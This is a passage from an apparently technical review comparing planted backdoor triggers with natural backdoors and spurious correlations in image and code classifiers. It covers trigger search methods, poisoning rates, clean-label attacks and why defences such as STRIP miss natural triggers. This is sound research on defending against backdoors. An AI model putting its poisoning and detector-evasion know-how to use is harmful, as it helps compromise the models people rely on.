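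A subtler version of this explanation is more convincing. A style trigger changes an existing photograph, so the piggy bank is still there when the picture takes on the texture of jellybeans. None of the nine tools searches for this kind of change. SNAFUE's candidates included 57,500 pictures from a catalogue of surfaces, but it pasted them into images as patches. A tester could instead apply each surface as a style to ordinary photographs and count how often the model gives the planted label. If wood grain ranked near the top, the problem would be the tools' search rather than people's ability to recognise textures.

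The survey didn't ask anyone to name a texture, so difficulty naming them probably doesn't explain the results. For patches and styles, the eight options were pictures, so people only had to match one picture with another. Wood grain is also a familiar texture, yet it had the lowest average of all 12 triggers, at 8%. Names may matter more for a method like TextCAVs, because Nicolson's list of concepts began with words similar to the ImageNet classes and so probably contains many more objects than textures.

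Casper and colleagues also gave the survey to CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match other pictures or text. CLIP doesn't need to put a texture into words, but its average confidence in the correct style was only 8%. This is weak evidence because CLIP has its own biases. For example, it put 63% confidence on "sandwich" when given TABOR's noisy pictures for the sandwich trojan, although only 12% of people chose that answer.

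Alternatively, the network may have learned only part of the style, as Cheng and colleagues' networks learned the purplish tint of their sunrises. It can't have relied only on traces common to all repainted pictures, because jaguar and elephant skin have different planted labels and each style triggers its label on any photograph. But it could have learned the typical colours of a jaguar without the spots. A tool might then reproduce those colours faithfully and still get no credit, because people would not see a jaguar in them. Casper and colleagues could test this by giving photographs each style's colours without its texture and checking whether the network still outputs the planted label.

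The answer format also differed between the types. For natural features, the options were words, and some of the wrong answers were easy to rule out. The alternatives to "fork" included a car, a refrigerator and a laptop, and the alternatives to "apple" included a goat and clouds. The donut had closer alternatives, such as a muffin and a croissant, and was the least recognised of the four objects. The sandwich also had close alternatives, including pizza and an omelette, but people did about as well on it as on the fork.

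Easy wrong answers may have raised the scores for natural features, but they can't explain why people did so much worse on styles than on patches, since both had pictures as options. The wrong answers for styles could still have been more confusing. Casper and colleagues chose wrong answers with similar colours or meanings, and two textures of similar colour may be harder to tell apart than a clownfish and another orange object. To separate these effects, a new survey could show each tool's pictures for all three trigger types to two groups, one choosing between words and the other between pictures. It could also include an open question so that people can say they recognise nothing.

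## Looking for equivalent triggers in models nobody tampered with

If an untampered model responds to some small patch as strongly as a poisoned model responds to its planted one, the planted patch is a fair imitation of a flaw that ordinary training produces. Tao and colleagues test for this by choosing a type of planted trigger and searching an untampered model for a trigger of the same form that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. They accept the trigger only if it changes the image no more than the planted one does, and they measure its success rate on the whole test set.

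### What counts as a natural backdoor

The definition compares a model f with a human judge f_h. Let g be the function that adds the trigger, t the target label, and L a loss that is small when an answer matches the intended label. A model has a backdoor if three averages over the inputs are small:

- E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η, so the model is accurate on ordinary inputs x with correct labels y.
- E[L(f(g(x)), t)] ≤ τ, so the same g produces the target label on most inputs.
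- E[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] ≤ γ, so a person would still give the input its original label.

Because nobody can compute f_h, Tao and colleagues replace the third condition with a limit on how much the trigger changes the image, Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β. Here h converts each image into the form in which they measure the change, and Φ is the distance between the converted images with and without the trigger. For patches, Φ counts the changed pixels. For blends, stripes and reflections, it is the largest change to any pixel, and for warps it is the overall size of the pixel changes. For filters and styles, h is a separate network that computes features of the image, and Φ compares those features.

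None of these conditions refers to how the flaw arose, so they cover planted and natural backdoors alike.

### The search

Tao and colleagues use two templates for g. One is the mask equation for patches and blends, except that the mask and the pattern may vary with the image. The other is g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x))), in which an encoder turns the image into features, one layer of adjustable weights alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. This suits filters and styles. The search then adjusts the template to minimise

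L(f(g(x)), t) + λk(Φ/β)ᵇ

The first term is small when the trigger works. The second penalises large changes, where λ, k and b are constants and b is greater than 1. If b were 10, (Φ/β)ᵇ would be about 0.001 for a trigger at half the size limit and about 58 for one at one and a half times the limit. The search can therefore use most of the allowed size with almost no penalty.

The researchers first ran the search on poisoned models, where it recovered effective triggers that mostly looked like the planted ones. They then ran it on 56 models downloaded from the internet: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer programs. For most trigger types, 100 to 300 images were enough for the search.

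The search found 315 natural backdoors, and every model had at least one. Three scanners designed for planted trojans found 24 (Neural Cleanse), 53 (ABS) and 65 (DualTanh). They found only patches, so the gap probably comes more from how many forms of trigger each program searched for than from how well it searched. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study, leaves out the two program-analysis models but still reports 315, so the count evidently does not include them.

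A patch covering 0.9% of the picture misled one ImageNet classifier (VGG16) on 93.82% of the validation images. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues compare it with covers 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative change its answer on 90% of reviews in two test sets. This presumably means 90% of positive reviews, because in their example the word turns a positive review negative. All 14 text classifiers had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

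### Which planted triggers have natural counterparts

The table gives the success rates of natural universal triggers on the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ten classes, random guessing would produce the target label 10% of the time.

| Form of trigger | Average success (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (half of another picture) | 99.9 | 99.9 to 100 |
| Faint signal added by a neural network | 96 | 73 to 100 |
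| Sunrise style | 90 | 74 to 98 |
| Patch | 88 | 76 to 96 |
| Blend | 86 | 61 to 100 |
| Patch with a computed pattern and position | 84 | 59 to 98 |
| Reflection | 80 | 60 to 92 |
| Stripes | 69 | 39 to 86 |
| Photo filter | 68 | 30 to 94 |
| Input-specific | 58 | 37 to 82 |
| Warp | 32 | 19 to 46 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that every form except the warp has a natural counterpart. The warp may be an exception because it only rearranges what is already in the picture, which limits the search's ability to create features of the target class. Tao and colleagues instead say that such twists do not happen in the real world, but neither do fixed patterns of noise, and blends still reach 86%.

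The result for composite triggers is less impressive than it looks, because the size limit lets the search replace half of the picture. In one example, the replacement resembles part of an airplane. A person shown half a car and half an airplane might hesitate too, so the third condition of the definition may not hold.

The other figures are also best cases, because each is the highest rate the search achieved on that model. Someone who plants a trojan can choose the target label in advance, while someone looking for a natural backdoor has to take whichever label works. Some natural triggers are also much weaker than their planted counterparts. Input-specific triggers worked more than 99% of the time when planted, compared with 58% for the natural ones.

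Natural triggers also give an attacker less choice of pattern. An attacker who tampers with a model can make Hello Kitty the trigger, but one who attacks an untampered model has to use whatever pattern a search finds. Doan, Xue and colleagues narrowed this difference in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*. They trained an image generator on photographs of flowers, then searched its possible outputs for a flower that makes a classifier give a chosen label. This method lets an attacker decide that the trigger will be a flower, but not which flower. The resulting patches worked on more than 95% of ImageNet images.

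Tao and colleagues also found a type of natural trigger that is not among the 20 planted attacks they surveyed. It changes the image's frequencies, the fine and coarse waves that add up to the picture, and leaves a pattern like raindrops on water. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers it worked 89.40% of the time on average. So the list of natural counterparts is limited partly by which triggers attackers have thought to plant.

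### Similar triggers with different traces

Although natural and planted triggers can match in form and strength, some defences are much less effective against the natural ones. STRIP, for example, mixes an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Tao and colleagues set it to reject 1% of clean images. For universal patches, it let through at least 20% of the triggered images on 17 of the 20 ImageNet classifiers. For filter-like triggers, it did not protect any classifier. Activation clustering also failed to separate the triggered images from clean ones.

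Tao and colleagues argue that a planted trigger is foreign to the data, while a natural one exploits features that the model uses for ordinary images. When STRIP mixes the input with another image, a natural trigger is obscured by similar features.

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in language models for code. In plots of a poisoned model's internal activity, inputs with planted triggers gradually formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while in a clean model, inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary code. The natural triggers were also weaker, working between about 1% and 74% of the time across three tasks. Planted triggers nearly always worked on the one task where the two kinds were compared.

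A defence that depends on separate clusters may therefore do well on planted trojans and miss natural backdoors with the same form.

### Causes and a possible remedy

Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers to the dataset mainly because the triggers transfer between models. They searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, although one filter-like trigger worked only around half the time on three of the models.

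In the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues added a test with three models, each trained on a random 80% of the training data. A patch made for one model worked on the others between 80.90% and 96.30% of the time, and all the patches were mostly blue. But two random 80% samples share, on average, 80% of their images, so the test hardly varies the data. Models trained on different photographs of the same ten classes would provide better evidence.

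Architecture and training also somewhat affect how well triggers work. Triggers usually worked better on models from the same architecture family. Training with smaller batches of images lowered the success rate by about 20 points, though most triggers still worked about half the time or more. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues likewise attribute natural backdoors in models that analyse compiled programs to defects in datasets or training.

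The remedy that Tao and colleagues propose is to keep generating natural triggers during further training, so that the model learns to resist them. They tried this on one CIFAR-10 classifier, once with patches and once with filter-like triggers. These are the success rates of new triggers before and after:

| Trigger searched for afterwards | Original model (%) | Retrained on patches (%) | Retrained on filter-like triggers (%) |
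|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.99 | 26.93 | 82.12 |
| Patch with a computed pattern and position | 75.36 | 11.48 | 52.86 |
| Input-specific | 21.02 | 9.56 | 13.04 |
| Composite | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Photo filter | 47.56 | 35.93 | 0 |
| Sunrise style | 89.87 | 73.28 | 35.83 |

Retraining mostly protects against the kind of trigger it uses, and it does nothing against composite triggers. Tao and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at less than 2%, but with patches it was slightly more, as accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. They wrote in 2022 that retraining can remove these backdoors, but in 2024 only that it might remove them to some extent, which fits the table better.

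### TrojAI's search for natural vulnerabilities

Researchers on the TrojAI programme worried that natural flaws in clean models might be setting off their detectors. They took the test models from the first 12 rounds and the best detector from each team. A clean model counted as a candidate for a natural vulnerability if at least half of these detectors misjudged it. Of the 1,730 clean models, 126 (about 7%) met this condition.

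Some of these could be coincidences. If three teams each wrongly flagged 15% of clean models independently, about 6% of the models would be flagged by at least two teams. The researchers therefore looked for properties that the candidates shared more often than random groups of the same size. In one round, the only such property was strong adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs so that the model learns to resist them. In another, half of the candidates were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. These patterns did not hold in every round, and the researchers could not tell whether the candidates really had vulnerabilities or were just unlike the models that the detectors handled well.

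The researchers then searched for actual patches that would fool the traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. They optimised each patch to make the model misclassify signs of one randomly chosen class, and to make the wrong answers consistent. They tried three patch sizes in the top right corner of the picture and three on the sign, and repeated each search five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as did the polygons the test team had planted.

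Large patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models. Small patches in the corner typically worked less than 20% of the time, and those on the sign did somewhat better. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always worked less than 10% of the time, although a plain black patch sometimes did better.

The main difference between clean and poisoned models was that some small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. When the starting class had a planted trigger, these patches produced the planted label in 73% of cases. Most of these patches also looked like the planted trigger, so the search had rediscovered the trojan. When the starting class had no planted trigger, the patches still produced a planted target label in 18% of cases.

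Poisoning can also make a model vulnerable to patches other than the planted trigger. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, created several effective alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data. Natural vulnerabilities are therefore best measured on clean models.

When the TrojAI researchers removed every patch that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, the success rates on clean and poisoned models looked alike. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities are weaker than planted triggers, which worked almost 100% of the time, and that small patches on the sign succeed at most 80% of the time. This ceiling makes sense only for the patches that remained after the removal, and it does not apply to larger ones. The researchers state it for patches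 that do share a label with a planted trigger, but that must be a slip, because they had just described such patches with success rates above 80%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, while the TrojAI researchers call planted triggers effectively a different class of attack. Much of this disagreement comes from patch size. TrojAI's small corner patch covers 0.4% of the image and its large one 3.5%. The large patch worked consistently well, and it is smaller than Tao and colleagues' planted example, which covers 4.6%. So the studies agree more closely about patches of similar size than their conclusions suggest.

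The TrojAI test was also harder, because a patch had to work on signs in different places in the street scenes and with added effects such as rain and fog. In Tao and colleagues' basic test, the patch stayed in the same place. When they let its position vary, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to 84%, and on one classifier it fell from 81% to 59%.

Adversarial training may explain some of the difference. The TrojAI classifiers had varying amounts of it, while most of Tao and colleagues' models had none. They tested its effect on five ImageNet classifiers. With weaker adversarial training, natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time. With the strongest, the search needed a patch larger than the limit, but the classifier's ordinary accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained one. The effect on filter-like triggers was erratic, with success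 rates of 20% at one training strength and 60% at a higher one.

Researchers can also describe the same trigger differently, and accurately, because they use different standards of comparison. Tao and colleagues would count a small patch that works 75% of the time as a natural backdoor, while the TrojAI researchers would consider it weaker than their planted triggers, which the test team had designed to work nearly every time.

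The TrojAI researchers also concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores, but their patch experiment is weak evidence for this. In the September 2022 round, only one of the 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' detectors, so there were almost no shared false alarms for natural vulnerabilities to explain. The experiment would have been more informative in a round with many misjudged models.

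In a further analysis, the TrojAI researchers used a broader definition, under which a natural vulnerability is any feature that makes the model wrong when it changes, even if the correct answer stays the same. They trained a classifier on more than a million satellite photographs and compared its error rates under different conditions, such as the time of day, with this score:

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

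Here p and p′ are the error rates under the two conditions, n and n′ are the numbers of photographs, and p* is the combined error rate. For military facilities, the score for photographs taken between 8 and 9 o'clock was −14.3, far larger in magnitude than chance would normally produce. But the score also depends on the number of photographs, and would double with four times as many at the same error rates. It cannot be compared with an attack success rate, and it counts any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

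### Universal adversarial perturbations under another name

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that, when added to almost any image, makes an untampered classifier mislabel it. Researchers find these patterns by optimisation, which is also how Tao and colleagues find natural backdoors, so a sceptic could argue that "natural backdoor" is only a new name for a known weakness.

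Tao and colleagues reply that universal perturbations are a narrower category. The original method limits the largest change to any pixel, has no particular target label, and only adds a perturbation to the image. It therefore does not cover patches, warps or composite triggers.

This reply works for filters and styles but not for patches. The 2017 toaster sticker, a visible patch with a chosen target label, already fits Tao and colleagues' definition of a natural backdoor. In the 2024 version, they describe existing work as fitting within their framework, which nearly concedes the point. Their contribution is to extend the search to many other forms and compare each with a planted trigger of limited size.

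In their study of code models, Chen and colleagues distinguish the two differently, arguing that a universal perturbation is an artificial pattern, while a natural backdoor comes from a feature of the training data that the model has learned as a shortcut. On this view, optimisation only reveals a weakness that ordinary inputs could also trigger.

Some of their examples fit this distinction better than others. One trigger is the variable name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", which makes a model classify defective code as sound. "Token" appears in only 0.01% of the samples in the dataset and "Choice" in none, so the model can hardly have learned the whole name as a shortcut. The name "filename" is a more convincing example, since it appears in 3.66% of the samples in another dataset. Replacing "path" with "filename" in a piece of insecure code raised it from sixth to second place in the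 results for "Read credentials from file", though preferring "filename" when the query mentions a file is hardly a malfunction.

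## Comparing a planted trigger with a learned spurious correlation

Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors by searching trained models. A spurious correlation is easier to trace to its source, because it starts with a feature that appears more often with one label than with others in the training data. Most planted triggers start the same way, so we can compare what networks learn from the two kinds of training data as well as how the trained networks behave.

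### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this doesn't work for photographs. Statistical methods for removing outliers usually assume that the clean data follows a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

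In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Another dataset could contain exactly the same pictures because some owners dress up their cats. No program given only the data could flag the hats in one dataset and not in the other.

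Khaddaj and colleagues add that some triggers need no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". The antlers are the better example, because a picture with an added tennis ball does show a tennis ball.

Every defence therefore has to assume something about the attack or the data. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples stand out inside the network, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, which is not true of the hat. Khaddaj and colleagues describe two other common assumptions that can fail. One is that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean pictures, but they can help when they have correct labels. The other is that the network can do well using only features that are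 more common than the poisoned examples, but many useful features in real datasets are rare.

This argument is convincing about what a program can infer from the data alone, but it doesn't show that the triggers testers usually plant are like natural features. The cats in hats had correct labels, whereas anyone who knows road signs can see that a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is mislabeled.

### Looking for the strongest feature

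Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of a picture. Let g(k) be the network's average output on unseen pictures with the feature, after training on exactly k pictures that have it. The output is the score for the picture's label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

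s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more training example containing it affects the network's response to it. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed a lot, while one more picture with grass in it makes little difference. A successful trigger has no effect when the training set contains no poisoned examples and a large effect when it contains all of them, so its strength must be high at some point as they are added. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

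To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, usually on a random half of the data. For each picture, they then fitted a formula that predicts a network's output from which pictures it was trained on. They used these formulas to search for groups of pictures that strongly raise one another's outputs. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training set (20% in one case) and retrained.

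Without a defence, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 10.67% and 75.58%. After the removal it was between 83.13% and 85.06%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did better on triggered pictures in six of the eight cases. The new method did better in the other two, where the poisoned pictures had correct labels and no alteration except the trigger. These two cases are the most like a natural spurious correlation. In one of them, accuracy on triggered pictures was 84.66% with the new method, compared with 71.27% with the older one.

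The assumption failed at first in one case with many relabelled pictures. The network could learn the trigger from half of them, so adding one more had almost no effect and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data solved the problem.

All eight cases used small artificial patterns, so the results don't show whether the method would find the hats. The method would also remove a tenth of an untampered dataset, possibly including the rare dog breeds. A tool that flags strong features whatever their origin might be useful to someone looking for natural flaws, but each case took about a day on 16 graphics cards, even with these small networks.

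### How few examples a network needs

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied features that appear in only a handful of training images. They added a pattern, such as a small shape in a corner or fixed noise over the whole image, to images of one class and kept the correct labels. Each dataset contained 50,000 or 60,000 small images of digits, clothing or everyday objects.

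The spurious score is the share of test pictures for which adding the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise, the score rose significantly after training on one to three altered pictures, for both target classes tested on all three datasets.

This is a lower bar than an attack success rate, because a rise from 5% to 16% counts even if the network's answer stays the same. Accuracy on pictures with the pattern began to fall further only at around 10 to 100 altered pictures. Three altered pictures can evidently affect a network, but the effect is much weaker than that of a working trojan.

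Patterns that changed the picture more were easier to learn. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between the size of the change and the spurious score ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset.

How easily a network learned a small pattern depended on its type. Simple fully connected networks needed fewer than 100 examples, a small convolutional network needed slightly more, and deeper networks hardly learned the pattern. However, Yang and colleagues tested the deeper networks only on the everyday objects, so the dataset may explain part of the difference. Having more weights did not make a network more susceptible. Yang and colleagues suggest that susceptible networks are the ones most sensitive to a few pixels, but in their own test the fully connected networks, which were the most susceptible, were the least affected by missing pixels.

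The association was also hard to undo. Yang and colleagues tried two approximate ways of removing the altered pictures' influence from a trained network. The first was to continue training on only the remaining pictures, for as long as the original training. The second was to estimate how the weights would have differed without the altered pictures and adjust them accordingly. Neither method noticeably lowered the spurious score, so an engineer who discovers a bad set of photographs may have to remove them and retrain from scratch.

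Yang and colleagues also tested natural features, so their study is a rare direct comparison. They used a dataset that records both the object in each picture and its context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed one context from the training data, then put back a few pictures of a single class in that context. For example, airplanes might be the only objects in autumn scenes. After training, they counted how many autumn pictures of other objects the network classified as airplanes.

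Ten such pictures raised the count significantly in five of nine combinations of class and context, and a hundred did so in every combination that used grass or dim light. Networks can thus learn both artificial patterns and real scenery from very few examples. Although the scenery was natural, Yang and colleagues arranged for it to appear with only one class. Natural correlations are less strict, since cows sometimes stand on beaches and sheep also stand on grass.

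### What false labels teach

A typical trojan differs from a natural correlation mainly in its labels. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pictures in ten equal classes, including "bird", and 2,000 of the pictures contain a red lantern.

In a relabelled version, the lanterns are spread evenly across the classes, and a tester changes the label of every lantern picture to "bird". In a natural version, 1,200 of the lantern pictures show birds and the other 800 show other things, all with correct labels. A tester could also add lanterns to 2,000 pictures of birds without changing any labels, which is called clean-label poisoning.

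| | Relabelled | Natural | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern pictures with the label "bird" | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Lantern pictures that really show a bird | 200 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| False labels | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of lantern pictures with the label "bird" | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of "bird" pictures with a lantern | 17% | 12% | 20% |

If a network recognised every object perfectly and ignored lanterns, its predictions would differ from 1,800 labels in the relabelled data. It could fit those labels only by memorising the pictures one by one or by responding to the lantern. In the natural data, its predictions would already match every label, so a lantern is useful there only when the rest of the picture is unclear.

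We can calculate how useful it is. In the natural data, 12% of bird pictures contain a lantern. If the other 800 lanterns are spread evenly over the nine other classes, about 0.89% of cat pictures contain one, so lanterns are 13.5 times as common with birds as with cats. Suppose a blurred animal is equally likely to be a bird or a cat, judging by everything except the lantern. The lantern should raise the probability of "bird" to 13.5/14.5, or 93%. But if the rest of the picture favours "cat" by 1,000 to 1, the probability of "bird" should be only 13.5/1,013.5, or about 1.3%. (This assumes that, within each class, lanterns are no more common in blurred pictures than in clear ones.)

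In the relabelled data, even the clearest picture of a cat has the label "bird" if it contains a lantern. The network therefore learns to let the planted trigger override the object, whereas it learns to rely on a natural correlation mainly when the object is unclear.

In the natural data, only the 800 exceptions penalise a network for answering "bird" whenever it detects a lantern. The clean-label data has no such exceptions, but a tester can easily add some. If 1,200 birds and 800 other objects get lanterns and every label stays correct, the numbers match the natural case exactly.

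### Why clean-label poisoning is weaker

Barni and colleagues' stripes and Liu and colleagues' reflections are clean-label triggers, and both needed many altered pictures. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a general pattern in which clean-label attacks need higher poisoning rates and still succeed less often. Khaddaj and colleagues' eight cases allow a rough comparison. The table gives accuracy on triggered pictures before any defence. A perfect attack would reduce this accuracy to about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class.

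| Poisoning method | 1.5% of training data | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled, two triggers | 19.90% and 49.57% | 12.92% and 10.67% | not tested |
| Clean-label, pictures made harder to classify | 75.58% | 41.89% | not tested |
| Clean-label, trigger only | not tested | 71.68% | 52.08% |

The networks trained on relabelled data also used a slightly different training procedure, so false labels may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large. At a rate of 5%, relabelling nearly always worked, while the plain clean-label trigger left accuracy above 70%.

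The "harder to classify" version comes from Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Before adding the trigger, they alter pictures of the target class, but so slightly that a person would still agree with the label. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the alteration pushes the picture towards other classes, which makes it harder for the network to learn from the object.

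A simplified model by Yang and colleagues helps to explain why this works. They analyse a linear classifier with two classes, where a share γ of one class has a spurious feature. When γ is small, the feature changes the classifier's output by about

γ · s² / (2(σₛ² + λ)) · (σ_c² + λ) / (σ_c² + λ + c²)

Here s is the size of the spurious feature and c is the size of the features that really define the class. The noise in each is σₛ and σ_c, and λ is a penalty on large weights. (Yang and colleagues print s² instead of c² at the end of the formula, but their own equations give c².)

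If λ = 0 and σ_c = 1, the last fraction is 1/10 when c = 3 and 1/2 when c = 1. Weakening the real features therefore makes the spurious feature's effect five times as large, with the same number of examples. A linear model is much simpler than an image classifier, but the same effect plausibly occurs when Turner and colleagues weaken the evidence for the real class.

Ordinary photographs contain nothing close to these computed alterations, but some are naturally hard to classify. In photographs of hockey, for example, the puck is often too small to see or outside the cropped image. A tester could add the trigger to photographs like these without changing anything else in them.

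### Spurious features in ImageNet classifiers

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for natural correlations in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it makes the network predict the class even when the object is missing. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the network labels a picture of an empty feeder "hummingbird".

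They started with a network that had been through adversarial training, because pictures optimised for such a network usually show recognisable objects. For each class, they looked at the features in the last layer, weighted by how much each one contributes to the class score. They then found the main ways in which these vary among the training pictures. This splits the score for class k into separate contributions:

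fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

One contribution might be large for hummingbirds in flight and another for hummingbirds at feeders. For each contribution, a plain grey image was optimised to increase it. If the resulting image shows a feeder without a bird and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder is probably a harmful feature.

A person examined ten contributions per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained. They include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and the American flag for flagpoles.

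Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 of these features, all without the matching object. They measured how well a classifier's probability for the class separates these photographs from photographs that do contain the object. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The network used for the search scored 0.630. Three stronger networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.803 and 0.882, and four that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored between 0.893 and 0.921. The associations persisted in these four even though the larger version has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, which should have weakened them.

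These scores don't measure how often a feeder alone leads a network to answer "hummingbird". A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four networks had already made that mistake, so the collection consists of successful cases. Measuring an attack success rate would require a random sample of feeder photographs.

The collection shows that different networks share many of these flaws, so comparing a suspect network with an untampered one could easily miss the feeder.

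A natural correlation can also override a clearly visible object. Some networks label a bee on a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. These feeders appear in no other class in the training data, so training included no counterexamples. The feeder's parts also look like flowers, which often appear with hummingbirds.

But exceptions don't always prevent the problem. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains in ImageNet, though more often with fireboats, and networks often misclassify fountains with jets as fireboats. Real networks can evidently give a feature more weight than the lantern calculation justifies.

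### Can explanation methods reveal an unknown signal?

Neuhaus and colleagues had no list of features to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether more common explanation methods also work without such a list. They planted the spurious signals, so their results are not direct evidence about natural correlations. But the labels were correct, so their design is closer to a natural correlation than a trojan that relies on relabelled examples.

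The study used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one example, the researchers put the tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They then added the signal to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the answer changed to the class with the signal. A network counted as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

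The tests covered three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces highlighted pictures, like the saliency tools in Casper and colleagues' test.
- Concept activation tests a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", much as TextCAVs does.
- Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced the answer.

For attribution, Adebayo and colleagues compared highlighted images on a similarity scale, where values above 0.75 mean high similarity and values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity. When a spurious network received a hand X-ray with the tag, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a perfect explanation, which highlights only the tag. These methods can therefore find a visible tag if the user knows to test an image that contains one.

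However, these methods also highlighted the tag in normal networks that did not rely on it, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. The similarities were higher for dog photographs, between 0.73 and 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network depends on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

An engineer who doesn't know the signal will probably look at explanations of ordinary pictures without it. On untagged hand X-rays, the similarity between explanations from spurious and normal networks was 0.75 for one attribution method, which would give the engineer little warning. It was between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these three methods also fail to reveal the tag, although their explanations look quite different at such low similarity. Comparing two normal networks would have shown whether explanations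 differ this much anyway.

They also asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
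| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about possible spurious signals and used concept activation clearly rejected the spurious network. The explanations were still somewhat useful without a warning, because people using two of the three methods rated the spurious network lower than the normal one. A rating of 3 might prompt an engineer to investigate, though it wouldn't stop a release.

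These networks also relied heavily on their signals. The 85% threshold excludes moderate correlations. In the X-ray example, every picture in the class had the tag, while only some hummingbird pictures contain a feeder. A natural correlation could easily be harder to find.

### Matching a planted trigger to a natural case

A tester who wants a planted trigger to stand in for a spurious correlation can measure a natural one first and copy its properties. For example, to imitate the correlation between feeders and hummingbirds, the tester could use an image editor to add a garden gnome to pictures of magpies, another ImageNet class, keeping every label correct. The planted correlation needs to match the natural one in four properties.

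**Frequency.** Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and part of one in another 15%. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures, so to match those rates, about 195 magpie pictures should show a whole gnome and another 195 part of one. Whole gnomes would then appear in about 1 in 6,600 of all training pictures. Casper and colleagues' natural-object triggers were more than four times as common, at about 1 in 1,500, and the pictures containing them had false labels.

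The planted trigger should be linked to its label in the same way as the natural feature it is compared with. Hummingbird feeders appear in only one class, so the tester should remove any gnomes from the other classes. If the natural correlation has exceptions, as with the water jet, the tester should count them in each class and add the same number of correctly labelled images containing the trigger.

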